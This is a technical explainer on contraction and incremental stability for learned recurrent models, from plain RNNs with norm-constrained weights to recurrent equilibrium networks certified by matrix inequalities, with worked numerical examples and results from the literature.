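# Contraction and Stability Guarantees for Learned Recurrent Dynamics

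## What it means for an error in a recurrent state to die out

A recurrent model reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Examples include recurrent neural networks, state-space models such as Mamba, the learned simulators that some robots use for planning, and the estimators that track a vehicle's position from noisy sensors. The hidden state holds everything the model retains about the past, so an error in it enters the next step's calculation and, through it, every later one. The error may fade, persist or grow, depending on the update rule and often on the inputs.

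Control theory calls a system contracting if any two runs given the same inputs approach each other at an exponential rate, so that an error in the state dies out. *Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation* (Bullo, Coogan and colleagues) traces the idea from Stefan Banach's work on fixed points to Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine, whose 1998 paper *On Contraction Analysis for Non-linear Systems* is the usual source for the modern definition. *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems* (Tran, Rüffer and Kellett, 2016) traces a related tradition, incremental stability, to German work on forced oscillators. *A Lyapunov approach to incremental stability properties* (Angeli, 2002) put it into a form that also handles systems with inputs. Both traditions compare runs with one another, whereas older stability theory compares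 a run with a resting point.

Engineers developed most of this for machines whose equations they knew. A learned model gets its equations from training, which does not by itself make them stable. Manchester, Revay and Wang (2021), in *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning*, point out that a fitted model with feedback is fairly often unstable even when the system that produced the data is stable. A proof that errors fade in a learned model has to be based on the model's weights.

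### Where the errors come from

Write the update as

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ),

where hₜ is the hidden state after step t, xₜ is the input at that step and f is the learned function. In the simple network that Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, give as an example, f is tanh(Whₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ): two weight matrices, W and B, followed by a function that squashes each coordinate into the range from −1 to 1. To study an error, run the model twice, once without the error (the nominal run) and once with it (the perturbed run), and follow the distance between the two hidden states.

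A memory fault or a single corrupted reading disturbs the state once, and afterwards the disturbed and undisturbed runs receive identical inputs. A miscalibrated sensor disturbs the inputs at every step for as long as it is in use. The model may also differ slightly from the system it imitates, in which case each step adds a small new error even if the inputs are perfect.

In the scalar recurrence hₜ = 0.9hₜ₋₁ + xₜ, a one-off error in the state dies out, but a constant disturbance to the input leaves a lasting error. If two runs receive the same inputs but start from states that differ by 1, the inputs cancel when one update is subtracted from the other, so the difference e follows eₜ = 0.9eₜ₋₁. It falls to 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35, after ten steps and is below 0.01 after 44. If the runs instead start from the same state but one has 0.1 added to every input, the difference follows eₜ = 0.9eₜ₋₁ +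 0.1. It reaches about 0.65 after ten steps and approaches 1, the size of the initial error in the first case, because at that size the tenth lost at each step equals the 0.1 added. If the disturbance alternates between +0.1 and −0.1, the additions mostly cancel and the lasting error is only about 0.05.

### A Jacobian norm below 1

In a nonlinear model, the Jacobian J(h, x) replaces the factor 0.9 and varies with the state h and the input x. It is the matrix of partial derivatives of the new state with respect to the old one, so a tiny difference δ in the state becomes Jδ one step later. The spectral norm ‖J‖ is the largest factor by which J stretches the Euclidean length of any vector.

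Suppose that ‖J(h, x)‖ ≤ L for every state and every input, with L a fixed number below 1. Take two states a and b and the straight line between them. As a point moves along that line from b to a, its image under f traces a curve from f(b, x) to f(a, x), and integrating the derivative along the way gives

f(a, x) − f(b, x) = ∫₀¹ J(b + s(a − b), x)(a − b) ds.

Every Jacobian under the integral turns a − b into a vector at most L times as long, so the two new states lie at most L|a − b| apart. Both runs receive the same input at the next step too, and the argument repeats. After t steps

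|aₜ − bₜ| ≤ Lᵗ|a₀ − b₀|.

The proof holds even if a and b start far apart, and it holds for any inputs, provided the runs share them. The bound on J must hold along the whole line. If it holds only in some region, that region must be convex and the runs must never leave it.

Euclidean length is one ruler among many. Choose an invertible matrix Θ and measure a difference v by |Θv|. This is a constant contraction metric if ‖ΘJΘ⁻¹‖ ≤ L < 1 everywhere, and the proof goes through unchanged in the new units. Translating the result back into ordinary length costs a constant K, the ratio of Θ's largest stretch to its smallest:

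|aₜ − bₜ| ≤ K Lᵗ|a₀ − b₀|.

Manchester and colleagues define a contracting model this way, with different notation. Lohmiller and Slotine let Θ vary over time and over the state space, and some learned controllers use this freedom. Tran and colleagues show that, for differentiable systems, contraction in this general sense is equivalent to an exponential bound with fixed K and L.

A measure of distance that changes needs limits, and Tran and colleagues bound it both below and above. Without the lower bound, one could "prove" that hₜ = 2hₜ₋₁ contracts, even though the distance between two trajectories doubles at each step. If the distance at step t is multiplied by 4⁻ᵗ, the measured distance halves at each step.

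### Errors that grow before they decay

A large constant K allows an error to grow before it dies out. Consider the recurrence hₜ = Ahₜ₋₁ + xₜ with two coordinates, where the matrix A has rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.9). When a model applies the same matrix at every step, errors die out from every starting point exactly when the matrix's spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. The spectral radius of A is 0.9, so errors die out in this example.

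An error can grow for many steps before it dies out. Suppose each step maps an error (a, b) to (0.9a + 5b, 0.9b). The error (0, 1) then becomes (5, 0.9) after one step and (5k·0.9ᵏ⁻¹, 0.9ᵏ) after k steps. The second coordinate shrinks at every step, but it also adds five times its value to the first, which peaks at about 19.4 at steps nine and ten. This temporary increase is called transient growth, and the error does not fall below its original size until step 55. The same mechanism amplifies a steady disturbance. Adding 0.1 to the second coordinate at every step eventually produces a constant error of 50 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second.

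The growth disappears under a suitable measure of length. If we multiply the second coordinate by a weight w before measuring length, the rows of the matrix become (0.9, 5/w) and (0, 0.9). A matrix with rows (a, b) and (0, a), where a and b are positive, has spectral norm (b + √(b² + 4a²))/2, which is below 1 exactly when b < 1 − a². The map therefore contracts when 5/w < 0.19, or when w exceeds about 26.3. With w = 50, the norm is 0.951. The error (0, 1) then starts with a weighted length of 50, which falls to 27 by step nine, when its ordinary length is near its peak. The dynamics haven't changed, but the bound now accounts for the growth through the constant K, which is 50. Raising w to 100 improves the rate to 0.925 but doubles K.

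A stable linear model always contracts in some metric. Manchester and colleagues recall that a matrix A has spectral radius below 1 if and only if some positive definite matrix P makes AᵀPA − P negative definite, which means that A contracts in the metric P = ΘᵀΘ. When A is fixed, this condition is linear in P, so it is a linear matrix inequality, which convex optimisation can solve.

Recurrent networks rarely apply one fixed matrix, though, and when the matrix changes between steps, the spectral radius of each one is a poor guide to whether errors die out. Manchester and colleagues use two matrices, one with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0), the other with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0.5), to show that stable matrices do not form a convex set. Each has spectral radius 0.5, but their average has spectral radius 1.25. Their product has rows (4, 1) and (0, 0) and spectral radius 4, so a model that alternated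 between these two stable updates could quadruple an error every two steps. No single metric makes both matrices contractions, because their product would then be a contraction too. The proof above therefore requires one metric that works for every Jacobian the model can produce.

Transient growth also limits what one can conclude from a linearised model. The Jacobian describes only tiny errors. An error that grows nineteenfold before decaying may leave the region where the linear description holds, and the linear system's eventual decay then does not guarantee that the actual error will die out.

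### Errors that arrive at every step

Let f now be the true update of some system and f̂ a learned approximation, and write ĥ for the state that the learned model carries. At each step the gap between ĥ and h has two parts. The old gap passes through the learned model, which multiplies it by at most L, the Lipschitz constant of f̂ (the largest factor by which a map can stretch the distance between two points). The model's own mistake comes on top. If |f̂(h, x) − f(h, x)| is at most ε at every state the true system visits, then

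eₜ ≤ L eₜ₋₁ + ε.

Substituting this bound into itself t times produces a geometric series:

eₜ ≤ Lᵗe₀ + ε(1 + L + … + Lᵗ⁻¹) = Lᵗe₀ + ε(1 − Lᵗ)/(1 − L).

The closed form on the right holds for L ≠ 1; for L = 1 the series simply adds up to tε. Below 1, the initial error fades and the accumulated mistakes never exceed ε/(1 − L). At exactly 1, the bound grows in a straight line. Above 1, both terms grow exponentially. With a one-step mistake of 0.01 and no initial error, the bound comes to:

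| L | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.096 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.0 | none |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | about 1,380 | none |

The four cases are hard to tell apart over ten steps, so a short test would not separate them reliably. The ceiling can also be high even when L < 1. At L = 0.99 the model contracts, but a constant error added at each step can still accumulate to a hundred times its size.

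A second way to split the gap uses the Lipschitz constant of the true system and the model's errors at the states the model itself visits. The bound has the same form but is harder to use, because the data for estimating ε come from states the true system has visited, and a designer can constrain L for the learned model but usually not for the true system. Even so, an ε measured on recorded data is still an estimate for unrecorded inputs.

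The recursion gives only an upper bound, so a value of L above 1 does not show that errors grow. In ordinary length, the matrix A above has norm 5.16, so the bound allows an error to grow more than ten-million-fold in ten steps, but the largest possible growth is actually 19-fold. With the second coordinate weighted by 50, L is 0.951, and the bound shows that errors die out. Much of the work in certifying a learned model is finding a suitable weighted norm like this one.

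The same recursion covers disturbed inputs. If a change of size d in the input moves the next state by at most Md, then Md replaces ε, and the lasting error is at most Md/(1 − L), measured in the same metric as L. For the one-number model this bound is 10d, which the constant disturbance of 0.1 reached exactly. If the output is the state itself, 10 is the model's incremental gain, the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of input sequences.

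Incremental input-to-state stability, δISS for short, is the general form of such a bound and the notion that Angeli's framework supplies. In the discrete-time definition of *Stability of discrete-time feed-forward neural networks in NARX configuration* (2020), any two runs a and b must satisfy

|aₜ − bₜ| ≤ β(|a₀ − b₀|, t) + γ(d),

where d is the largest difference between their inputs. The function β grows with the initial difference and falls to zero with time, while γ is zero at zero and grows with d. A contracting model whose response to inputs is bounded as above satisfies this with an exponential β and a γ proportional to d.

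The decay function need not be exponential, and the function for disturbances need not be linear. The update h/(1 + |h|) brings any two runs together, but a state that starts at 1 is at 1/11 after ten steps and 1/101 after a hundred, which in the long run is far slower than any fixed exponential rate. Smaller disturbances also have proportionally larger effects. A constant input of 0.1 moves the resting state from 0 to 0.37, while an input of 0.01 moves it to 0.105.

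Continuous-time contraction theory gives bounds of the same form, with the rate c at which differences decay in place of 1 − L. Bullo and colleagues consider a contracting system whose resting point drifts because a parameter keeps changing. The initial error decays exponentially, and the remaining error is at most proportional to the parameter's rate of change divided by c², so halving c quadruples the bound. One factor of 1/c comes from how far the resting point can move for a given change in the parameter, and the other from how far the state lags behind the resting point.

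### Bounded, stable and contracting

The older way to prove stability uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity V that is never negative and falls along every run. In Manchester and colleagues' version for a model without inputs, V must drop at each step by at least c|h|² for some positive c. The drops can total at most V(h₀), so the sum of all the |hₜ|² is at most V(h₀)/c, which is finite, and the state must go to zero.

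Such a function shows where runs end up. To compare two runs, V must take both states as arguments and decrease as they approach each other. The discrete-time test in *Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems* (2025) requires V to lie between two increasing functions of the distance between the states and to decrease at each step, apart from an allowance for the difference in inputs. If such a V exists, the system is δISS. For a broad class of recurrent networks, the proof in *An incremental input-to-state stability condition* (2022) uses the squared distance in a constant metric as V, which connects the Lyapunov approach to the contraction argument.

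In a linear system, stability of the origin is equivalent to convergence of all runs to one another, because the difference between two runs obeys the same equation as a single run without inputs. This equivalence fails in nonlinear systems, and Manchester and colleagues give the double pendulum as an example. Its energy never rises and its motion stays bounded, but the motion is chaotic when it starts from a large swing.

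A tanh network can behave in the same way. Tanh keeps every coordinate of the state between −1 and 1, so no error can grow without limit, but nearby runs may still separate quickly within those bounds. Gonzalez (2026), in *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation*, studies a closely related network that applies tanh before the weight matrix. It has 100 units, mild sinusoidal inputs and random weights scaled by a number g. As Gonzalez raised g from 0.5 to 2.0 over 20 random seeds, the network passed from predictable behaviour into chaos.

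The quantity behind that statement is the largest Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which tiny differences grow or shrink along one run:

λ = lim (1/t) log‖Jₜ Jₜ₋₁ ⋯ J₁‖ as t → ∞.

To estimate λ, Gonzalez starts with a vector of length 1. At each step, he multiplies the vector by the Jacobian, records the logarithm of its new length, and rescales it to length 1. He then averages the logarithms. If λ is negative, tiny errors shrink on average. If it is positive, they grow roughly like exp(λt), and more accurate measurements help little. For example, if λ is 0.1 per step and the tolerance is 1, an initial error of 0.01 leaves about 46 usable steps, and an initial error a hundred times smaller leaves only about 92.

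If a network contracts everywhere at rate L, then λ is at most log L on every run. But a negative λ on a run does not imply contraction everywhere. For example, the one-number network hₜ = tanh(2hₜ₋₁) has two stable resting points, near 0.96 and −0.96. Runs started at 0.01 and −0.01 end up 1.9 apart and stay there, although the exponent along each is about −1.8. That exponent means a tiny error near either resting point shrinks to about a sixth of its size at every step, but it does not guarantee that either run will recover from an error large enough to push it across zero. A network can use two such resting points to hold a bit in long-term memory, and contraction everywhere would erase that bit.

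Gonzalez studied a noisy system with the same layout, a particle in a landscape with two wells. Differences shrink inside the wells and can grow on the ridge between them. Because the particle spends most of its time in the wells, the exponent was −0.0145, which means errors shrink by about 1.4% a step on average. They do so even though the contraction proof does not apply, since no bound below 1 on the Jacobian norm holds over the whole landscape. Gonzalez considers this partly good news, because a network that contracts everywhere may be of little use for classification, while one that contracts only locally could be useful.

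Because the exponent is a long-run average, it also leaves out transient growth. Gonzalez and colleagues account for this growth by assuming that the norm of any product of k successive Jacobians is at most a·exp(λk), where the constant a ≥ 1 allows for overshoot. This assumption is slightly optimistic. For the matrix A, no finite a works at the exact rate of 0.9 per step, because its powers contain an extra factor of k, so the bound needs a slower rate such as 0.951. An exponent is easy to compute from a recorded run, but it describes only that run, whereas a bound on the Jacobian over all states and inputs is a certificate that also covers untested runs.

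### Agreement and accuracy

Contraction means that runs of the same model on the same inputs converge, even if the model doesn't match the true system. Suppose the true system is hₜ = 0.9hₜ₋₁ + xₜ and the learned model is ĥₜ = 0.8ĥₜ₋₁ + xₜ. With a constant input of 1, the true state settles at 10, while the learned model settles at 5 from any starting state. If an engineer corrupted the learned model's state, it would recover faster than the true system would, but to the wrong value.

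The error recursion accounts for this exactly. At the true resting state of 10, the learned update returns 9 instead of 10, so ε is 1 and ε/(1 − L) = 1/0.2 = 5. A smaller L does not help if it increases ε too much. A model that always returns 0 has L = 0, so any two of its runs agree after one step, but with this input its error stays at 10.

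## Plain recurrent networks with constrained weights

A plain recurrent network uses the tanh update given earlier, here with U as the input weights and a constant vector b added:

hₜ = tanh(Whₜ₋₁ + Uxₜ + b).

For these networks, a bound on W alone can guarantee that errors fade. If two runs with the same inputs are in states h and h′, their arguments to tanh differ by W(h − h′), because Uxₜ and b cancel. This difference is at most ‖W‖ times as long as h − h′. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so applying it cannot increase the distance, and the new states are at most ‖W‖·|h − h′| apart. If ‖W‖ is below 1, the network therefore contracts in ordinary length with L = ‖W‖, whatever the inputs.

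Miller and Hardt (2019), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, credit this condition to a 1994 paper by Jin, Nikiforuk and Gupta and show how to enforce it in training. After each gradient step, they compute the singular values of W, which are its stretch factors along perpendicular directions, and reduce any that are 1 or more to just below 1. This is simple but slow, because every update needs a full decomposition of the matrix. A cap just below 1 also gives only a weak guarantee by itself. At L = 0.999, the bound allows an error to take up to 693 steps to halve.

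### How many past inputs matter

Contraction limits how much of the past a network can use. Miller and Hardt compare a contracting model with a truncated copy that starts from a zero state k steps ago and reads only the last k inputs. The copy is a feed-forward network because its output depends on a fixed number of inputs. The full model is in state hₜ₋ₖ when the copy starts, and both then receive the same inputs, so their states at time t differ by at most Lᵏ|hₜ₋ₖ|.

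It remains to bound |hₜ₋ₖ|. Suppose that no input is longer than B, that a change of size d in the input moves the next state by at most Md, and that the model stays at zero when its input is zero. The geometric series from the error recursion then keeps the state within MB/(1 − L). The two models agree to within a tolerance ε once

k ≥ log(MB / ((1 − L)ε)) / log(1/L).

With MB = 1, this gives the following windows:

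| L | Inputs needed for ε = 0.01 | Inputs needed for ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 66 | 88 |
| 0.99 | 917 | 1,146 |
| 0.999 | about 11,500 | about 13,800 |

A tenfold stricter tolerance requires relatively few extra inputs. The contraction rate has a much larger effect on the window, which grows slightly faster than 1/(1 − L).

Miller and Hardt also prove a version for training. If one model trains on full sequences and the other on windows of length k, both with a step size that falls like 1/t, their outputs after N steps agree to within ε, provided k is at least of order log(N^β/ε). The falling step size keeps small differences in their gradients from compounding until the weights no longer resemble each other. The guarantee weakens quickly as L approaches 1, since the bound on β grows like 1/(1 − L)³. In random test problems with L = 0.75, the gap between the weights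 scaled roughly as the theorem predicts, but the bound failed with constant or more slowly falling step sizes.

### What the constraint cost in practice

To measure how much contraction hurts performance, Miller and Hardt trained one-layer plain networks and LSTMs, which add gates that control what the state keeps, on four tasks. In the first, the network predicts which of 88 piano keys sound next in Bach chorales. In the second, slot-filling, it labels the words of airline queries with roles such as departure city. The other two are language modelling, by word and by character. They tuned the settings for the unconstrained model, then retrained with the contraction constraint using the same settings. Lower is better in every row except slot-filling.

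| Task (measure) | Plain, unconstrained | Plain, contracting | LSTM, unconstrained | LSTM, contracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chorales (negative log-likelihood) | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Slot-filling (F1 score) | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Words, WikiText-2 (perplexity) | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Characters, Penn Treebank (bits per character) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The constraint barely reduced the plain networks' performance. The LSTMs lost considerably more performance on language, but their constraint was much stricter. It kept the forget gate, the fraction of its stored content that an LSTM cell carries over at each step, below 0.64, so only about 1% of the content could remain after ten steps. Miller and Hardt suspect that a weaker sufficient condition for stability would narrow the gap.

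They also found signs that the unconstrained language models were contracting on real text. Using inputs from the training data, they searched by gradient ascent for the two states that separate fastest. For the LSTMs, even the worst pair they found was closer together after about 80 steps on characters and 100 on words. The search can miss a worse pair, so this result does not guarantee contraction. On the music task, by contrast, unconstrained models trained on short windows could stretch differences about 3.5-fold in a step, and they had better test scores than the constrained ones. With longer windows, the factor fell to about 1.5 and the advantage disappeared.

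Miller and Hardt conclude that when constrained and unconstrained models do equally well, either the task needs no long-term memory or the unconstrained model has none. Their experiments can't show that contraction is harmless on a task where the answer depends on an input from many steps earlier.

### Why forgetting errors means forgetting inputs

A recurrent network retains an old input only through its effect on the current state. How much remains can be measured by comparing two runs that differ in that one input and receive identical inputs afterwards. Contraction shrinks the difference between their states just as it would shrink an error of the same size caused by a memory fault, so the network loses useful information along with errors.

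*The Cost of Long Memory* (Song, 2026) quantifies this trade-off. The inputs are independent Gaussian numbers, and the target is a weighted sum of all of them, where the jth most recent input has weight cj^−α with α above 1. In a contracting model, the average effect of that input on the output is at most a constant times Lʲ⁻¹. If α = 1.5, L = 0.9 and both constants are 1, the target weight at j = 100 is 0.001, but the average effect in the model is at most 0.00003. The squares of these shortfalls add up to an error that no choice of model weights can remove at that L.

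The bound implies that, for an error of τ, the margin 1 − L can be at most of the order of τ^(1/(2α−1)), times a logarithm, so the factor L must move closer to 1 as the error shrinks. With α = 1.5 the exponent is 1/2, so reducing the error a hundredfold requires a margin about ten times smaller, ignoring the logarithm. This raises the upper limit on accumulated errors, ε/(1 − L), about tenfold.

Song's experiments suggest that the mismatch in decay rates causes the loss of accuracy, rather than the power law itself. A contracting linear model left 0.0007% of the variance unexplained when the target's memory decayed exponentially at the model's own limiting rate, and 1.1% when it followed a power law. When the target decayed exponentially but more slowly than the model could, 4.5% was unexplained, and adding units did not help. Raising L towards 1 steadily reduced the linear model's error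 on the power-law target. A gated nonlinear model stopped improving partway through this increase, so an L close to 1 is necessary but doesn't guarantee accuracy.

Several groups have trained networks with ‖W‖ held at 1, aiming for the boundary where differences neither shrink nor grow. *Learning infinite context windows in recurrent architectures via spatial neural computing* (2026) argues that standard recurrent networks cannot hold that balance robustly, because their gradients either vanish or explode once perturbations depend on the inputs.

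### A cell that stores one bit

A network can keep information indefinitely if it does not contract the distance between some pairs of states. For example, the one-unit network hₜ = tanh(2hₜ₋₁) from earlier settles near +0.96 or −0.96, and the sign of its state stores one bit.

The slope of the update is 2 at h = 0, 1 at h = 0.44 and only 0.17 at the resting point, +0.96. If a fault lowers the state by 0.1 from the resting point, the error is below 0.004 two steps later. If a fault lowers the state to 0.01, recovery to within 0.01 of the resting point takes nine steps, because the distance from zero can at most double at each step. If a fault pushes the state below zero, the state never returns to +0.96.

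The cell contracts locally but not globally. On the interval from 0.5 to 1, the slope is at most 0.84 and the update maps the interval into itself. The proof from the Jacobian bound therefore applies, and the distance between any two runs that start in the interval shrinks by at least 16% per step. The same is true between −1 and −0.5. No metric can extend the result to the whole range, because the two resting points stay apart. A task with more than two states to track needs more such regions.

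The local guarantee can also cover inputs. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, study this cell with an input uₜ added inside the tanh. They show that inputs below a certain threshold cannot change the sign of a settled cell, however long they last. The threshold is about 0.53 for a weight of 2 and about 1.30 for a weight of 3. A single input of −2, however, immediately flips the sign of a cell with weight 2 and state +0.96, which is how a network would write a new bit. If inputs to the same cell stay within ±0.4, a state that starts above 0.88 stays above 0.87, and the distance between any two such runs shrinks to at most 0.48 times its previous value at each step, which certifies contraction for these ranges of states and inputs.

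Small changes to the state have almost no lasting effect, which keeps the stored bit safe but makes it hard to learn what to store. Ten steps after a small change near +0.96, only about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ of it remains, and a gradient passing back through those steps shrinks by the same factor. Bengio and colleagues prove that gradients shrink in this way whenever a network holds information robustly around an attractor, a set of states to which nearby runs converge. In their experiments with a single unit, training converged less often as sequences grew longer. *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (2023) likewise states that a system with two stable states works perfectly as working memory but is not ideal for learning dependencies over arbitrarily long times.

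Training can still succeed. *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory* (2020) tested recurrent cells that can switch between having one stable state and having two. The networks read images of handwritten digits one pixel at a time, with 300 blank pixels after each image. The bistable cells classified 97.6% of the images correctly, while an LSTM classified 11.2% and a GRU, another gated network, 10.8%, barely better than guessing. Without the blank pixels, all of them scored between 96% and 99%. On a separate denoising task, more units in the middle layers became bistable as relevant inputs arrived, so these networks did not have to be bistable all the time.

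*Beyond exploding and vanishing gradients* (2019) describes how a network acquires such memories during training by passing through bifurcations, at which its attractors change. In the one-unit cell, this happens when the weight passes 1. The resting point at zero becomes unstable, and two new resting points appear, one on each side of it. Miller and Hardt's projection prevents this bifurcation by cutting the weight back below 1 after every update.

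### Contracting networks that fail the norm test

As with the matrix A earlier, a norm above 1 does not rule out contraction. Let W have two identical rows, (0.9, −0.9), so that its norm is 1.8. Let e₁ and e₂ be the errors in the two units, and let d = e₁ − e₂. Both units receive the same error, 0.9d, which the tanh multiplies by a factor between 0 and 1, s₁ in the first unit and s₂ in the second. The new value of d is 0.9(s₁ − s₂)d, which is at most 0.9 times the old one in size. The errors therefore shrink to zero, yet Miller and Hardt's projection would reduce every entry of this W to just under 0.5 in size.

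The argument depends on tanh never decreasing. If the activation function could have a slope of −1, s₁ − s₂ could be as large as 2, and d could grow by a factor of 1.8 at every step.

Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026) turn this observation into a general test in *Contracting Neural Networks*. They consider two classes of activation function, one with slopes between −1 and 1 and the other with slopes between 0 and 1. The second class includes tanh, the logistic sigmoid and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

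To see where the test comes from, let e be the error in the state, so that We is the error in what the units receive, and let y be the error after the activation function. With slopes between 0 and 1, each yᵢ lies between 0 and (We)ᵢ, so yᵢ((We)ᵢ − yᵢ) is never negative. Multiply each of these products by a positive number, collect the numbers in a diagonal matrix Q, and add up: yᵀQ(We − y) ≥ 0. Contraction in a metric P means that yᵀPy ≤ L²eᵀPe. This is certain to hold if

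yᵀPy − L²eᵀPe + 2yᵀQ(We − y) ≤ 0 for all vectors e and y,

because the last term on the left is never negative for errors that can actually occur. The left side is quadratic in e and y together, so the requirement amounts to a condition on one matrix, with blocks −L²P and WᵀQ in its first row and QW and P − 2Q in its second: it must have no positive eigenvalue. For a given W and L the condition is linear in P and Q, which makes it an LMI.

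Setting P = Q = I gives the norm test. If the activation function may also have negative slopes, Gokhale and colleagues show that the corresponding condition allows little more than the norm test, since it holds exactly when some rescaling of the individual units brings the norm of W below 1. If the slopes are never negative, it helps to let P mix the units. For the matrix above, Q = I and a P with rows (1.05, −0.95) and (−0.95, 1.05) certify a rate of 0.924. In ordinary length, the bound has a constant factor K of about 4.5. Memory is still limited, because K only lengthens the window of relevant inputs, here by 19 steps.

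Here, a Hopfield network is one that applies the activation function before the weight matrix, as the network in Gonzalez's chaos experiment does. Gokhale and colleagues prove that W passes the test for Hopfield networks exactly when its transpose passes the test above. They also treat continuous-time versions, in which each state decays towards zero while the network drives it. These versions contract for more weight matrices. For example, a single unit with a self-weight of −5 contracts in continuous time, but in discrete time it ends up alternating between values near +1 and −1.

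Gokhale and colleagues call their conditions sharp. The longer *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2026) defines this to mean that no tighter condition follows from combining the slope inequalities in this way. For symmetric weights in continuous time, the test also gives the best possible rate, which is 1 − α when the largest eigenvalue α lies between 0 and 1. In general, an exact check for the whole class of activation functions would have to cover every pattern of slopes 0 and 1, which means 2ⁿ matrix inequalities for n units, or about 10⁷⁷ for a network of 256. The LMI can be checked in polynomial time, but a network that fails it may still contract, particularly if its inputs never drive the units through all those patterns.

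Stability of the linearised network is too weak a test for contraction. Gokhale and colleagues give a continuous-time example in which W has rows (0, 4) and (−4, 0). Without the activation function, every run spirals into the origin. But when the second unit saturates and stops responding, contraction requires the metric P to weight the second coordinate more than four times as heavily as the first. When the first unit saturates, contraction requires the reverse, so no fixed P works in both cases.

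The same paper derives a formula that generates admissible continuous-time matrices from free parameters, an approach that recurrent equilibrium networks extend. Gokhale and colleagues used the formula in an image classifier whose output is the resting state of a contracting network. The classifier reached 78.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 134,000 parameters, compared with 74.0% for an earlier design with 172,000. Their network also changes its weights with each image, so the wider set of matrices may not account for the whole gain.

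Even this wider set excludes the one-bit cell. For a single unit with self-weight w, the discrete-time inequality reduces to |w| ≤ L. In a larger network, every diagonal sub-block of the matrix must also satisfy the condition, so the same inequality holds for each unit's self-weight. Any network with a self-weight of 2 therefore fails the test, whatever its other connections.

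## Recurrent equilibrium networks, which contract by construction

The matrix inequality in the previous section tests a network with fixed weights. Training changes the weights at every step, and any step may take the network out of the certified set. Miller and Hardt cut W back after each step, which is easy because the norm test doesn't require searching for a metric. A less restrictive test has to find the metric along with the weights, so it contains products of unknowns, such as QW, and is no longer linear.

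*Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (Revay, Wang and Manchester, 2021) avoids this with a formula that turns any list of numbers into the weights of a contracting network, so gradient descent can adjust the numbers without constraints. The recurrent equilibrium network (REN) is based on two earlier designs.

### Two earlier sets of contracting networks

Revay and Manchester (2019), in *Contracting Implicit Recurrent Neural Networks*, put a redundant invertible matrix E in front of the new state, so a one-layer update is Ehₜ = σ(Fhₜ₋₁ + Uxₜ + b), where σ is the activation function. Because many pairs of E and F describe the same network, E can absorb the choice of metric, which makes the contraction condition linear in the weights and the metric jointly.

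The metric can only give each unit its own weight, but even this admits more networks. In Revay and Manchester's example, W has rows (0.8, 1) and (0, 0.8) and norm 1.44, so it fails Miller and Hardt's test. Weighting the second unit by √10 lowers the norm to 0.974. Fixing both E and the metric at the identity recovers Miller and Hardt's set. Revay and Manchester then predicted the joint angles of a person's left leg from the movement of the other limbs. Almost all their networks outperformed the corresponding norm-constrained ones, and some unconstrained networks were unstable, with unbounded errors.

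*A Convex Parameterization of Robust Recurrent Neural Networks* (Revay, Wang and Manchester, 2020) introduces the robust RNN, which adds a linear part to the update. The method lets the metric mix coordinates and uses the fact that common activation functions never decrease. Revay et al. prove that the class contains every contracting implicit RNN and every stable linear system. It also allows the earlier matrix with two identical rows (0.9, −0.9), which no weighting of separate units can certify.

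However, training was slow. A barrier term kept the weights inside the certified set, and a line search shortened any step that would have left it. An epoch took 37.6 seconds, compared with 18.7 for an LSTM and 10.1 for a plain network.

### A layer defined by an equation

A REN has a hidden state hₜ and a vector wₜ of neuron outputs:

hₜ = Ahₜ₋₁ + Bwₜ + Uxₜ + b,

wₜ = σ(Chₜ₋₁ + Dwₜ + Vxₜ + c).

The first line is a linear system driven by the inputs and the neurons. The second line gives the neurons the previous state, the input and, through D, one another's outputs. The model's output yₜ is a weighted sum of hₜ₋₁, wₜ and xₜ, plus a constant.

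With D = 0, this is a robust RNN. If D has nonzero entries only below its diagonal, each neuron depends only on earlier ones, so a computer can evaluate them in order. A deep feed-forward network has this form, with its layers stacked in w, so RENs contain all such networks as well as both earlier classes. With a full D, w appears on both sides of its equation, and an iterative solver has to find it.

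Such an equation can have several solutions. For a single neuron, w = tanh(2w) has three: 0 and about ±0.96, the resting points of the one-bit cell. Revay and colleagues rule this out by requiring a diagonal matrix Λ with positive entries for which

2Λ − ΛD − DᵀΛ is positive definite.

For one neuron, the condition is D < 1. The condition ensures that the equation has at most one solution for a given state and input. Suppose w and w′ are both solutions, and let v = w − w′. The neurons' inputs then differ by Dv. Because the slopes of σ lie between 0 and 1, vᵀΛ(Dv − v) ≥ 0. But the condition makes this quantity negative unless v = 0, so w = w′. Proving that a solution exists requires a separate argument.

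### The contraction inequality, block by block

Now compare two runs with the same inputs. Let e be the difference between their old states and v the difference between their neuron outputs, so the new states differ by Ae + Bv. As in the test for plain networks, the slope restriction gives vᵀΛ(Ce + Dv − v) ≥ 0, and the network contracts in a constant metric P if, whenever e and v are not both zero,

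eᵀPe − (Ae + Bv)ᵀP(Ae + Bv) − 2vᵀΛ(Ce + Dv − v) > 0.

In matrix form, these four blocks must make up a positive definite matrix:

| | e | v |
|---|---|---|
| **e** | P − AᵀPA | −CᵀΛ − AᵀPB |
| **v** | −ΛC − BᵀPA | 2Λ − ΛD − DᵀΛ − BᵀPB |

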